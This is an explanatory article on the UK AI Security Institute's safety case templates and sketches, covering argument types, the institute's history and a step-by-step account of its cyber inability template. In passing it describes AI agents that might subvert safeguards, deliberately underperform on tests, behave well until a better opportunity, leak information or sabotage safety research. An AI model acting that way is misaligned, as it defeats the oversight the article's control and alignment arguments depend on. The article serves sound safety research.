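# Safety case templates and sketches written by the UK AI Security Institute

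## What a safety case is and what the institute is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in nuclear power, aviation, rail and defence write them before large decisions, such as whether to build a plant or put a vehicle into service. Since 2024, researchers have been trying to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Between November 2024 and May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, co-wrote three example arguments that an AI company might one day make about its own systems. They cover a model's hacking ability, the safeguards around a model, and a model's honesty, and none is a finished safety case for a real product.

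### The definition

The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*, a statement of plans from August 2024, takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and must establish that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

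That last condition matters a great deal for AI. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the first of the institute's three documents, points out that a developer cannot effectively withdraw an open-source model because other people will have copied it. The safety case for releasing such a model therefore needs more foresight than the case for offering the same model through a service that the company can switch off.

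"Safe" here means that the remaining risk is acceptable. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for its own projects, calls for evidence that every identified risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Writers on AI have sometimes expressed the limit as a number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gives an example in which a risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more reaches one in ten million.

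According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case differs from other safety paperwork because it is an argument about outcomes. The developer can't just supply test results or a checklist of good practices it followed. It has to explain why they add up to an acceptable risk, and the reader should assume that the system is unsafe until the explanation is persuasive. Buhl and colleagues also distinguish a safety case from a safety framework, the company-wide policy in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. In a safety case, the developer has to justify the framework's thresholds as well as show that it kept to them.

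Normally, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it for flaws, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator acts on it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the safety case and acts on it.

### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

Safety case writers usually draw the argument as a diagram, using one of several notations. The institute's three documents use Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Goemans and colleagues chose it over the main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation, because its diagrams are easier for newcomers to read.

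For example, a host has baked a birthday cake, and one guest is allergic to peanuts. The claim is that this guest can safely eat the cake. The evidence is the labels on the ingredients, none of which lists peanuts. The argument, which connects the evidence to the claim, is that a cake contains only what went into it, so if no ingredient contains peanuts, neither does the cake. This depends on a side-claim, that the host has checked every ingredient. A defeater is a statement that would undermine the claim or its evidence if it were true. Here it might be that the host cut the cake with a knife that had peanut butter on it, which would endanger the guest even if every label was accurate.

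Someone who had never thought about knives could look at the side-claim, ask what else might have got into the cake, and find the defeater. The main practical reason to use the notation is that it makes the premises, meaning all the claims and assumptions the conclusion depends on, easy for a critic to find.

Real safety cases combine many such steps. Goemans and colleagues describe broad claims at the top that nobody could prove directly, and claims at the bottom narrow enough for a test result to settle. Most of the steps between them use one of two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as the host did with the ingredients, and its side-claim is that the parts cover the whole. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to examine. A cook who judges a whole pot of soup by one spoonful is using substitution, and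 the side-claim is that the spoonful is representative.

AI testing relies heavily on proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for real tasks. A developer cannot have a model attack a real power station to find out whether it could break in, so it tests the model on an exercise instead. The claim that the exercise closely resembles the real task is a side-claim, and the developer needs separate evidence for it. Besides test scores, Goemans and colleagues list mathematical proofs, case studies, expert opinions, development logs and independent reviews as possible evidence.

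### Templates and sketches

The institute publishes two kinds of unfinished safety case. A template is a reusable argument that a developer fills in for a particular system. A sketch is a best guess at the argument for one hypothetical system. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues explain in a post on the institute's website, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that both are needed because nobody yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier AI system is safe.

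In kitchen terms, a template is a form with blanks for the ingredients and labels. A sketch is a full argument about a cake that nobody has baked, with a note where a laboratory test for traces of peanut should go. A template can be used for many systems but gives little detail about any of them, while a sketch is detailed but relies on guesses that may not hold for the next system. The August 2024 statement acknowledged this trade-off and favoured a mixture of the two, for breadth and depth.

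The difference also affects what a company can do with the documents. A developer with a present-day model and a set of test results can try to complete a template. It cannot complete a sketch that relies on methods nobody has invented, but it can use the sketch to see which methods are missing. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) present the institute's third document, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, for this purpose. They do not think anyone could yet build a strong argument on it, and they use it to identify the most important gaps in the evidence.

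### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

The institute's documents also share a way of classifying arguments that comes from outside government. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments by their reason for concluding that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases, traces the institute's later work directly to this framework.

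In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. In the usual version described by Clymer and colleagues, a red team (testers who play the attacker) first lists the ways in which users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The testers then design proxy tasks that any system able to carry out these plans could do. The developer trains the system on the tasks, and it still fails. The argument also has three other premises. The training must have brought out the system's full ability, which is called elicitation. The system must remain incapable while it is in use, even as people modify it. And the red team must be roughly as good as real users at thinking up harmful plans. Clymer and colleagues expect this last premise to be hard to justify, since outsiders may combine a model with other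 software in ways the testers never considered.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system could do serious harm if left unrestrained, and relies on the safeguards around it. The developer deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that some users and some AI systems will pursue the best plan available to them, and has to show that the plan would fail. Capability still matters, because the developer is claiming that the system can't get past the safeguards, which is a narrower claim than that it can't do serious harm.

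An alignment argument holds that the system would not do the harmful thing even though it could. Clymer and colleagues called this "trustworthiness", while *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses the term "alignment". The evidence is good behaviour across a wide range of tests, or a reason to think that the training produces good behaviour. However, testing never quite matches use. A system may meet situations in use that its tests did not cover, misbehave on rare inputs that no tester tried, or behave well in tests only because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.

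The last type of argument is deference, in which AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers vouch for another system's safety. No one should rely on these advisers without first having an argument that the advisers themselves are aligned. None of the institute's three documents attempts a case of this kind.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four categories in this order as AI systems grow more powerful. The shift can be gradual. In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a post that introduced the cyber template, the AI Security Institute warned that confidence in an inability argument should start to fall as test scores approach the level considered dangerous. The categories can also overlap. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues concede that their sketch might count as alignment, control or a combination, because it tolerates a small share of bad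 outputs and relies on the setting to keep them harmless.

The institute's three documents take up the first three arguments:

- The cyber inability template (November 2024), written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a reusable argument that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
- The control sketch (January 2025), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing serious harm even if it tried.
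- The debate-based alignment sketch (May 2025) argues that training by debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, could make an AI research agent honest enough not to sabotage its developer's work.

### The institute and its powers

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute on 2 November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced in April of that year. The launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave it the task of testing the safety of new types of AI. It was also set up to carry out basic safety research and to pass information between companies, governments and the public.

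The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It adds that the institute's tests would not aim to designate any AI system as safe, and that the institute would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The institute relied on pledges from the leading companies for access to their models. The department did, however, want the institute's research to supply technical tools for governance and regulation.

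The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later the minister responsible, Peter Kyle (2025), told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on, which was serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. He said questions of bias and free speech belonged elsewhere in the department. He also allowed that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and both sketches are about danger from the models themselves. Because of the renaming, the cyber template carries the old name and the debate sketch the new one.

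The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology when it drafted all three documents. In July 2026 the government broke up that department and assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government, according to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's official page, *AI Security Institute*, now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, and the two bodies jointly issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* in October 2026.

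The new name and new department brought the institute no new powers. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), speaking as minister for AI, described a staff of more than 100 technical specialists who test the most advanced models independently, and said that the government had been working with the companies and with Washington to retain access to models before release. That access had just been interrupted. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked the companies in September to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days. The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it could not insist. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science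 and Trade Committee, lists this lack of statutory powers among the gaps in British policy, and proposals to fill it are now before Parliament.

The institute is therefore an unusual author of safety cases. It does not build the systems, so it will never submit a case for a product of its own, and it cannot demand a case from a company, reject a weak one or stop a release. Its templates and sketches are "regulator-side" documents only in the sense that government staff wrote them with outside experts, partly for officials who might one day have to review real safety cases. For now, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues expect safety cases to be most useful inside AI companies, where the same organisation writes the argument and decides whether to accept it.

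## The institute's drafting programme and its partners

The institute began by testing models. In its October 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it described its mission as developing an empirical understanding of frontier AI safety and said it had spent its first year on the systems it expected to reveal the most about the frontier. By then it had also begun drafting safety arguments for models that did not yet exist.

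If a model fails a good hacking test, its developer has grounds for saying that it cannot hack. If the model passes, the developer knows only that it could be dangerous without safeguards, and needs a different argument, with different evidence, before releasing it. In its August 2024 statement, the AI Security Institute said that existing models lacked the abilities needed for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from testing were enough for now. It warned that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument.

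Drafting also let the institute spell out reasoning it was already using. When it introduced the cyber template three months later, it said it implicitly makes the inability argument whenever it uses capability tests to show that a system is safe.

### The plan of August 2024

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote the August statement. Two AI companies had already mentioned something like a safety case in their plans for more dangerous models. Anthropic had used the term "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind had described a safety case that a red team would validate. But Irving thought nobody could yet write a full case for a model much more advanced than those of 2024, because the writer would have to assume the results of experiments not yet run.

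Researchers also disagreed about basic questions, including whether a sufficiently capable model would try to get round its safeguards and whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves by using other AI systems as assistants. Irving saw this as a reason to start early, since critics can do more with a specific draft than with a general assurance. He similarly answered people who expected progress to stall before the severe risks arrived that, if nobody knows whether it will, someone should prepare in case it does not.

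The institute aimed to act as a "hub" for research on safety case sketches, and Irving gave the hub three functions. Its staff would do their own research, working out how safety arguments might be structured and writing sketches for particular safety methods. They would advise AI companies, civil society organisations and research groups, and give them places to share work. They would also evaluate other people's sketches informally, including by red teaming, in which attackers look for a premise in the argument that fails. The institute can do all of this without legal powers, but only for companies and researchers who choose to take part.

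The statement listed the partners the institute had already found:

- two frontier AI companies, which it did not name
- Apollo Research, on tests that examine a model's internal workings
- Redwood Research, on AI control and the threats that control is meant to stop
- the Centre for the Governance of AI, on the types of evidence a safety case can use
- another unnamed organisation, on automating AI safety work

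Irving planned to add work on "guaranteed safe AI", a family of proposals for systems with strong quantitative guarantees, and was talking to researchers in system safety and forecasting. The partnerships with the Centre for the Governance of AI and Redwood led to the cyber template and the control sketch. The results of the work with the two companies are harder to trace, partly because of the institute's plan for sensitive collaborations. People with different expertise would inspect the work, and the institute would then publish only the components and lessons suitable for a wider audience.

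Irving wanted the sketches to be detailed, even where this meant a lot of guessing. A detailed argument about part of a system is easier to check for gaps than a broad argument about all of it, and it gives a better idea of whether a safety method would work. He accepted that the sketches would apply less widely than templates like those engineers had already written for autonomous vehicles.

Irving had promised sketches for models more advanced than any in existence, with a focus on loss of control. The programme's first product, published in November with the Centre for the Governance of AI, was instead a template for present-day models, about people using a model to hack. The institute called it a proof of concept, meant to show that a developer could already write part of a safety case by assembling tests that companies and governments were running anyway. It added that a full case, even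 for a current model, would also have to cover the company itself, including such things as its safety culture and staff training. It made sense to start with an inability argument, because Goemans and colleagues considered this the simplest and best understood kind available, but it was also the kind that Irving expected to stop being enough.

In the November post, the institute said it was working on safety cases for models of medium capability, where the developer would need safeguards against misuse as well as an inability argument, and for models of high capability, which might deliberately do badly on tests or try to subvert their safeguards. It also asked developers who wanted to apply the template to a real system to get in touch.

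Some of the programme's vocabulary spread quickly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind used the Ministry of Defence definition of a safety case that Irving had used, and cited both Irving and the ministry. The paper also described inability and control cases for the misuse of the company's models. This is good evidence that the company had read Irving's statement, but only weak evidence that the institute's drafts changed what the company did, because DeepMind had included safety cases in its plans before Irving wrote.

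### How a company would use a safety case

In February 2025 the institute turned from how to write safety cases to how organisations would use them. *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl et al., 2025) presented the method as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers. It linked safety cases to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By February 2025, companies had published more than 11 safety frameworks, but they still needed a way to show that a particular model met the company's framework. The institute proposed safety cases for this purpose.

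Buhl, Hilton and colleagues drew the procedure as a diagram in the post that accompanied the paper. A writer sends the safety case to a red team, which either returns it with comments or approves it and passes it to a decision-maker. The decision-maker can also reject it with comments, or approve it and act. The Centre for the Governance of AI had already described a similar sequence of author, reviewer and decision-maker in October 2024. As a red team, the reviewers are supposed to try to break the argument, not just check that the document is complete.

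The post gives three examples of the procedure in use. In the most formal, a developer writes a safety case to check that a forthcoming system meets the commitments in its safety framework, and may send it to a third party for red teaming. In the second, engineers are deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing money from a bank. They check how much the refusals would matter to the overall argument in a safety case that the company has been revising throughout development. In the third, someone has posted a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's refusals, on social media. The company's response team consults the case written when the system was released to see whether it covers this jailbreak and whether the existing safeguards are enough.

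Most of the readers in these examples work for the company. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues could imagine companies later sharing their cases with third parties and publishing them in some form, as they already do with model cards, which describe a model's abilities and tests. The diagram does not include a regulator or show who appoints the red team. Inside a company, the writer, the red team and the decision-maker could all report to the same executive. Irving had touched on this problem in August, when he wrote that a red team's failure to find a flaw is worth something only if a separate argument shows that the team was capable and had good reason to look hard. The February post does not explain how a company would make that argument about its own staff.

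Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how to word the top claim of a case, which notation suited frontier AI best, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far an argument or test result would carry over from one system to another. Uncertainty about the top claim makes review difficult in practice, because a red team can't judge whether an argument succeeds until it knows exactly what the argument is supposed to establish. Whether arguments carry over matters more for templates, which are useful only to the extent that an argument made for one model holds for the next.

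### Turning gaps into research problems

In spring 2025 the institute found another use for unfinished safety arguments. Its understanding at the time, set out in the March post *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, was that control methods did not scale reliably past a certain level of AI capability, because auditing would become too hard for humans. Later models would therefore need to be aligned. The institute planned to break alignment into a mapped set of problems, then direct money and effort from universities and industry towards them.

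The institute's new alignment team supplied the method in May. The institute published a general research agenda on 6 May. According to techUK (2025), a technology trade association, alignment and control was one of the agenda's three main areas. The team published *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025) on 7 May and posted the debate sketch as its first example on 8 May.

The team thought alignment research lacked coordination. A theoretical method is of little use without an efficient way to run it, and an experiment means little without a theory of why its result should hold for stronger models, so the value of each project depends on what other people are doing. Because these connections are hard to see, researchers tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that the whole effort needs. A safety case sketch shows the connections by setting out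 the full argument for a proposed method and marking where evidence is missing. Each gap can then be given to whoever is best placed to fill it.

One example from the agenda is a model that behaves well in every training exercise but would behave badly on some slightly different input. A developer relying on the debate argument needs to rule this out. The team defined a task called "eliciting bad contexts", which is to find the inputs that would make a given model misbehave. This gives researchers who study the internal workings of models a narrower goal than explaining an entire neural network. Researchers who design training methods can do their own work on the assumption that someone else will solve the task. In a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau suggested that finding such inputs efficiently would probably require tools that look inside the model.

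Another hole is that the people who judge the debates may be consistently wrong about certain questions. The team proposed to assume that the judges are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, without trying to list their errors, and to ask whether the rules of the debate could detect when errors of that size would change the answer. A complexity theorist who has never worked on AI safety can understand the problem in this form. The team wanted to recruit such people, along with game theorists, cognitive scientists and anyone able to run experiments with human participants. It estimated that the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

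The agenda lists 14 problems from the team's debate research, half empirical and half theoretical. The team acknowledged that many items are not yet concrete enough to work on and that the problems were not new. The sketch's contribution was to define what researchers have to solve and what they may assume. This modest claim gets some support from a commenter on the post, who did not expect debate to work as a route to alignment but thought the subproblems would be useful anyway.

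In March the institute was offering grants of up to £200,000 through its Challenge Fund. By August it was also running *The Alignment Project*, with grants of up to £1 million. The launch post lists backers that include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, so one of the companies that might eventually write an alignment case is helping to pay for the missing evidence. In the post, the institute acknowledges that many of its alignment questions centre on debate and related methods, and says it will bring other areas up to the same level of detail. It had written one detailed alignment sketch, based on debate, so it knew most about the gaps in that approach. Researchers with other ideas had fewer ready-made problems to apply for, although the institute invited them to apply anyway.

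These statements give safety case drafting three purposes. A reusable argument succeeds if a developer can fill it in for a real model. A reviewable argument succeeds if a critic can find its weakest premise, so a rejection may be a sign that the process works. A research agenda succeeds if outsiders solve the problems in it, even if nobody ever completes the original argument. The cyber template is mainly meant for reuse and the debate sketch is mainly a research agenda, while both are meant to be open to review. The purposes also conflict, because wording general enough to reuse gives a reviewer less to challenge, and the gaps that make a sketch useful to researchers would be reasons to reject it if a company submitted it for approval.

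### Who wrote the documents

The institute wrote the first two documents with outside co-authors. The third had four authors, all of whom worked for the institute, though two also had posts elsewhere.

| Document | Authors at the institute | Authors at partner organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber inability template, November 2024 | Tomek Korbak, Jessica Wang, Benjamin Hilton, Geoffrey Irving | Arthur Goemans (lead and corresponding author), Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jonas Schuett, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI |
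| Control sketch, January 2025 | Tomek Korbak (first author), Benjamin Hilton, Geoffrey Irving | Joshua Clymer, Buck Shlegeris, both at Redwood Research |
| Debate-based alignment sketch, May 2025 | Marie Davidsen Buhl (first author, also at the Centre for the Governance of AI), Jacob Pfau (also at New York University), Benjamin Hilton, Geoffrey Irving | None |

Hilton and Irving worked on all three papers. The template lists Buhl only at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but the debate sketch lists her at both the Centre and the institute.

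The control sketch follows most directly from the partnerships of August 2024, since Redwood was already the institute's partner on control. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues consider a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company and argue that it will not leak sensitive information. The argument has three premises: that testing brought out the agent's full ability to leak information, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in testing, and that the developer is cautious when it predicts the real risk from the test results. The argument therefore depends on how well the tests represent real use, which is also a central difficulty for the cyber template. This is harder to establish for the control sketch because the developer has to assume that the agent may be working against it.

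Both sketches are about agents that a company uses internally, whereas the cyber template is about whether to deploy a model. The sketches' focus on internal use fits the institute's view that safety cases would first be useful for decisions within companies. Members of the public will not be customers for these agents and have no obvious way to find out whether the company wrote a safety case for them.

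Joint authorship gave the institute, a young testing organisation, knowledge it would have needed time to build up. Buhl had led the Centre for the Governance of AI's general paper on safety cases, which appeared a month before the template. Redwood specialised in control. Clymer was also first author of the 2024 framework that sorts safety arguments into four categories, and the idea for it came from seeing a research training stream on safety cases that Shlegeris was offering. The institute therefore wrote its control argument with two of the people behind the classification it was using. Their involvement probably made the sketch more expert, but it also made the sketch a less independent test of whether the categories are the right ones.

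The same mixture of authors makes it hard to say whose views the documents express. The cyber template's lead author worked for an independent research organisation, so the template does not necessarily state a government position. Goemans and colleagues say in a footnote that their risk models, the specific paths from a model's abilities to real harm, come mainly from earlier work by Nevo and colleagues, with input from the institute. They do not say who contributed the remaining premises. An outside author may have written any of these, so the institute's public role may not explain them.

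The institute's web page for the cyber template lists five authors but omits Schuett and the lead author, Goemans, so a reader could easily think the institute wrote the template alone. The institute does not generally leave out outside authors, since its page for the control sketch lists both Redwood authors, though it gives no affiliations.

The debate sketch lists only institute staff as authors, but it too depends on outside work. Pfau credits Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind with leading the development of the debate rules that the sketch is based on. Irving was first author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. The institute's most detailed alignment argument is therefore about a method that its chief scientist helped to invent, which may explain the choice of subject better than anything in the institute's public mission.

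### After the third document

The institute has published little that it calls safety case work since then. The safety case category of its blog contains three posts, the latest from February 2025. The full index, which runs to 26 October 2026, lists no new template or sketch from 2026. A paper could be missing from the blog, since neither the control sketch nor the debate sketch has its own entry. Still, there is no sign of the steady series of sketches that Irving described in 2024.

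*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, another worked example, appeared in May 2025. It sets out how a developer might argue that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. The institute presented it on its blog under red teaming. It matches the medium-capability case that the institute said in November 2024 it was working on.

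In 2026 the institute worked mostly on the evidence that such arguments would need. In February it announced the first 60 projects funded by the Alignment Project, whose total funding had reached £27 million, though a similar round in 2026 is unlikely, according to the project's website. The institute also continued the alignment tests of real models that it had been reporting since at least November 2025. These tests covered the danger that the debate sketch had treated as hypothetical. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research, but confirmed none. A developer could cite a result like that in an alignment case, but would still have to argue that the models behave the same way outside the situations that the testers thought to create.

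The institute's most recent statement of direction, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), focuses more on practices than on arguments. In it, the institute offers to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, and repeats that it is not trying to impose requirements on them. AI companies have also started to write their own safety case documents. Google DeepMind has written a case arguing that a model is incapable of scheming, which is discussed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). OpenAI issued early guidelines for safety cases about training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

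## The cyber inability template, step by step

The cyber inability template is the only one of the institute's three documents that applies to models that already existed when it came out. Goemans and colleagues built it around tests that companies were running in 2024, and set out what else has to be true for a poor score on those tests to show that a model is safe to release.

They began with hacking because the near-term danger was fairly well established and other researchers had already described how different kinds of attackers operate. They chose inability, the simplest kind of argument, partly because developers were already relying on it, openly or not, for the systems of 2024. A month earlier, Buhl and colleagues had sketched a shorter inability argument, in which the developer sets a red line for each of several dangerous abilities and shows that the model has crossed none. The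 template covers only one danger but works through the argument in more detail, down to a test score.

The template is a branching diagram, and Goemans and colleagues work through one branch in detail. The attacker in this branch is a "technical non-expert", for example a data analyst or an engineer with little or no knowledge of cybersecurity. This person wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as the computer systems of a water company. From top to bottom, the developer claims that:

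1. deploying the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk
2. the model would not make attackers more capable of conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards
3. it would not make a technical non-expert more capable of attacking critical infrastructure
4. it performs below a set threshold on exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses
5. it scored no higher than a junior security professional when testers ran the exercises

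The steps between these claims depend on side-claims, so a critic can accept the test score but reject the conclusion by rejecting one of the side-claims.

### The threshold for unacceptable risk

The top claim is part of a larger one, that the model is safe overall, which Goemans and colleagues leave outside the template. To support the larger claim, a developer would write a separate case for each kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control. The side-claim is that these cases cover every major danger, and that risks acceptable one at a time are also acceptable together. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support the side-claim with assessments by third parties, including government authorities. A developer could also use an engineering method such as failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system could fail.

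The top claim depends on what counts as "unacceptable", and the template gives no figure for it. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because nobody could reliably check whether a frontier AI system had exceeded a numerical one. Linking test scores to a numerical threshold would also have suggested a precision that did not exist. They admitted that a qualitative threshold leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

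They cited *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which compares AI with older industries, where numerical limits on risk are normal. In the British nuclear industry, for example, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to settle decisions, and warned that a limit might give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommended that a company first decide how much risk it would accept, then use this to help work out which model abilities would be too dangerous, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those abilities.

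The template covers the testing but assumes that someone else has already decided how much risk to accept. Goemans and colleagues point out that this decision is a value judgement because it depends on the benefits of AI as well as the harms. They leave it to someone outside the safety case, so the case does not discuss benefits.

In November 2024 that outside judgement did not exist. Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate people to make it, and the institute was not a regulator. At the Seoul summit in May, 27 nations had agreed to work together on thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The UK government also announced that 16 companies had promised at the summit to define their own, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". When the AI Security Institute introduced the template, it said that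 the paper did not consider what the thresholds should be and that the international work was still under way. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues still listed acceptable risk among the unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026). They found that developers mostly used thresholds for model abilities, which often leave out other factors that affect the risk, such as how many attackers there are and what they want.

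A developer can complete most of the template without knowing the limit, because the lower claims concern whether the model makes attackers more capable, not how much damage would follow. The limit matters when the developer decides which attacks are bad enough to need testing. If nobody else has set it, the developer in effect sets it by making that choice.

### Known and unknown attacks

The first step down divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) quotes the diagram's claims that the model would not help attackers use conventional methods "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards", and that it "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Goemans and colleagues separate the two because a developer can list known kinds of attack and test for them, but cannot write a test for a method that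 nobody has thought of.

For novel attacks, they propose that the developer keep watch after release. The developer has to provide three pieces of evidence:

- that it monitors the model, the products that other people build on it and the wider threat landscape
- that it has a procedure for revising the safety case if the monitoring turns up a new danger
- that it has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline quickly

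Government's second role is in monitoring, where Goemans and colleagues expect developers to work with specialist organisations, including government authorities, that collect intelligence on threats. The revision procedure brings the template closer to practice in other industries, where, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, engineers develop a safety case from the start of a project until they decommission the system.

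However, this evidence does not support the claim as worded. Good monitoring would show that the developer could limit the harm from a novel attack, but it would not show that there is no risk of one. Monitoring and emergency shutdown also count as safeguards under the template's own definition, which includes any technical or social mechanism for managing the risks of deployment. An inability argument is supposed to hold without safeguards, but this half of the argument relies on them. Goemans and colleagues may have accepted this because, as of 2024, no language model had led to a novel kind of cyberattack, and they regarded the possibility as speculative.

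Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters and leave developers to answer them. The first is that a novel attack could do its damage before anyone notices and responds, especially if it comes from a product built on an open-source model. The second is that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. A written emergency procedure is evidence that staff know how to switch the model off, but much weaker evidence that executives would let them do it when the model earns most of the company's income.

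The side-claim for this step is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack that matters. It is the first of three side-claims that the template assumes without evidence. Goemans and colleagues argue that it needs none because conventional and novel are opposites, so the claim is true by logic. But they define a conventional attack as one that uses well-understood techniques "currently observed" in practice, and a novel attack as one that uses "currently unknown methods". A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has used yet fits neither definition. A developer could close the gap by defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional, but would then have to monitor for known techniques that attackers had not yet adopted as well as unknown ones.

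### The easiest attacks first

For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. Methods include writing malicious software and sending personalised emails that trick people into revealing sensitive information. Targets range from heavily defended infrastructure to "soft targets", which are anything other than critical infrastructure. There are seven kinds of attacker, several of which match levels in a study by Nevo and colleagues on preventing the theft of AI models.

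| Attacker, from least to most capable | Skills | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security skills | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill, little or no cybersecurity | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | One to three years of professional experience, or a less skilled criminal hacker | Up to $1,000 and several weeks |
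| Cybersecurity practitioner | Three to ten years of experience and a technical specialism | Up to $1,000 |
| Cybersecurity expert | Not defined | Not defined |
| Moderately resourced state, or a commercial hacking company | Many specialists across the whole field | $1 million to $10 million and several months |
| Well-resourced state | Specialists across the whole field, with state infrastructure | $10 million to $1 billion and years |

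The model "uplifts" an attacker if it makes them as effective as a more capable kind of attacker, one further down the table. In the example, the developer has to show that the model would not raise the technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice. These two attackers have the same money and time, so the difference between them is skill, which an AI model might supply.

Seven attackers, several methods and a range of targets produce far more combinations than anyone could test. Goemans and colleagues therefore allow the developer to test only the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that if a model cannot help with the easiest attacks, another area of high concern is unlikely. The institute similarly wrote in its post that a model incapable of the easiest risky actions is "very likely" to be incapable of harder ones.

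This inference is reasonable when the harder attack needs all the skills of the easier one and more. It is weaker when the two attacks need different skills, because models and people don't always find the same tasks hard. A model might fail an exercise that a student could manage and do well on one that would take a professional a week. It also matters who is using the model, because one that doesn't help beginners might still help experts. A half-correct suggestion could be useless to a data analyst, who can't tell which half to trust, but valuable to a professional who can.

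The template's main example, a technical non-expert attacking a water company, isn't the easiest attack by the template's own scales. A non-technical novice is less capable, and a small shop would be easier to attack. A model's inability to help someone attack a water company is little evidence that it couldn't help them attack a shop, because the inference runs only from easy attacks to hard ones. Goemans and colleagues presumably mean the easiest attack that would cause unacceptable harm. To identify it, the developer again needs a threshold for unacceptable harm, which nobody has set.

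To justify its choice of risk models, the developer can cite work by authoritative third parties or ask outsiders to check its own analysis. The defeater is that some methods of attack are secret for national security reasons, so a developer might unknowingly leave out an important risk model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with the government, particularly national cybersecurity authorities, which gives government a third role. That could improve the list of attacks, but it would make the safety case harder to review. If an agency told a developer in confidence that the list was complete, a reviewer without access to the secret information would have to take the agency's word for it.

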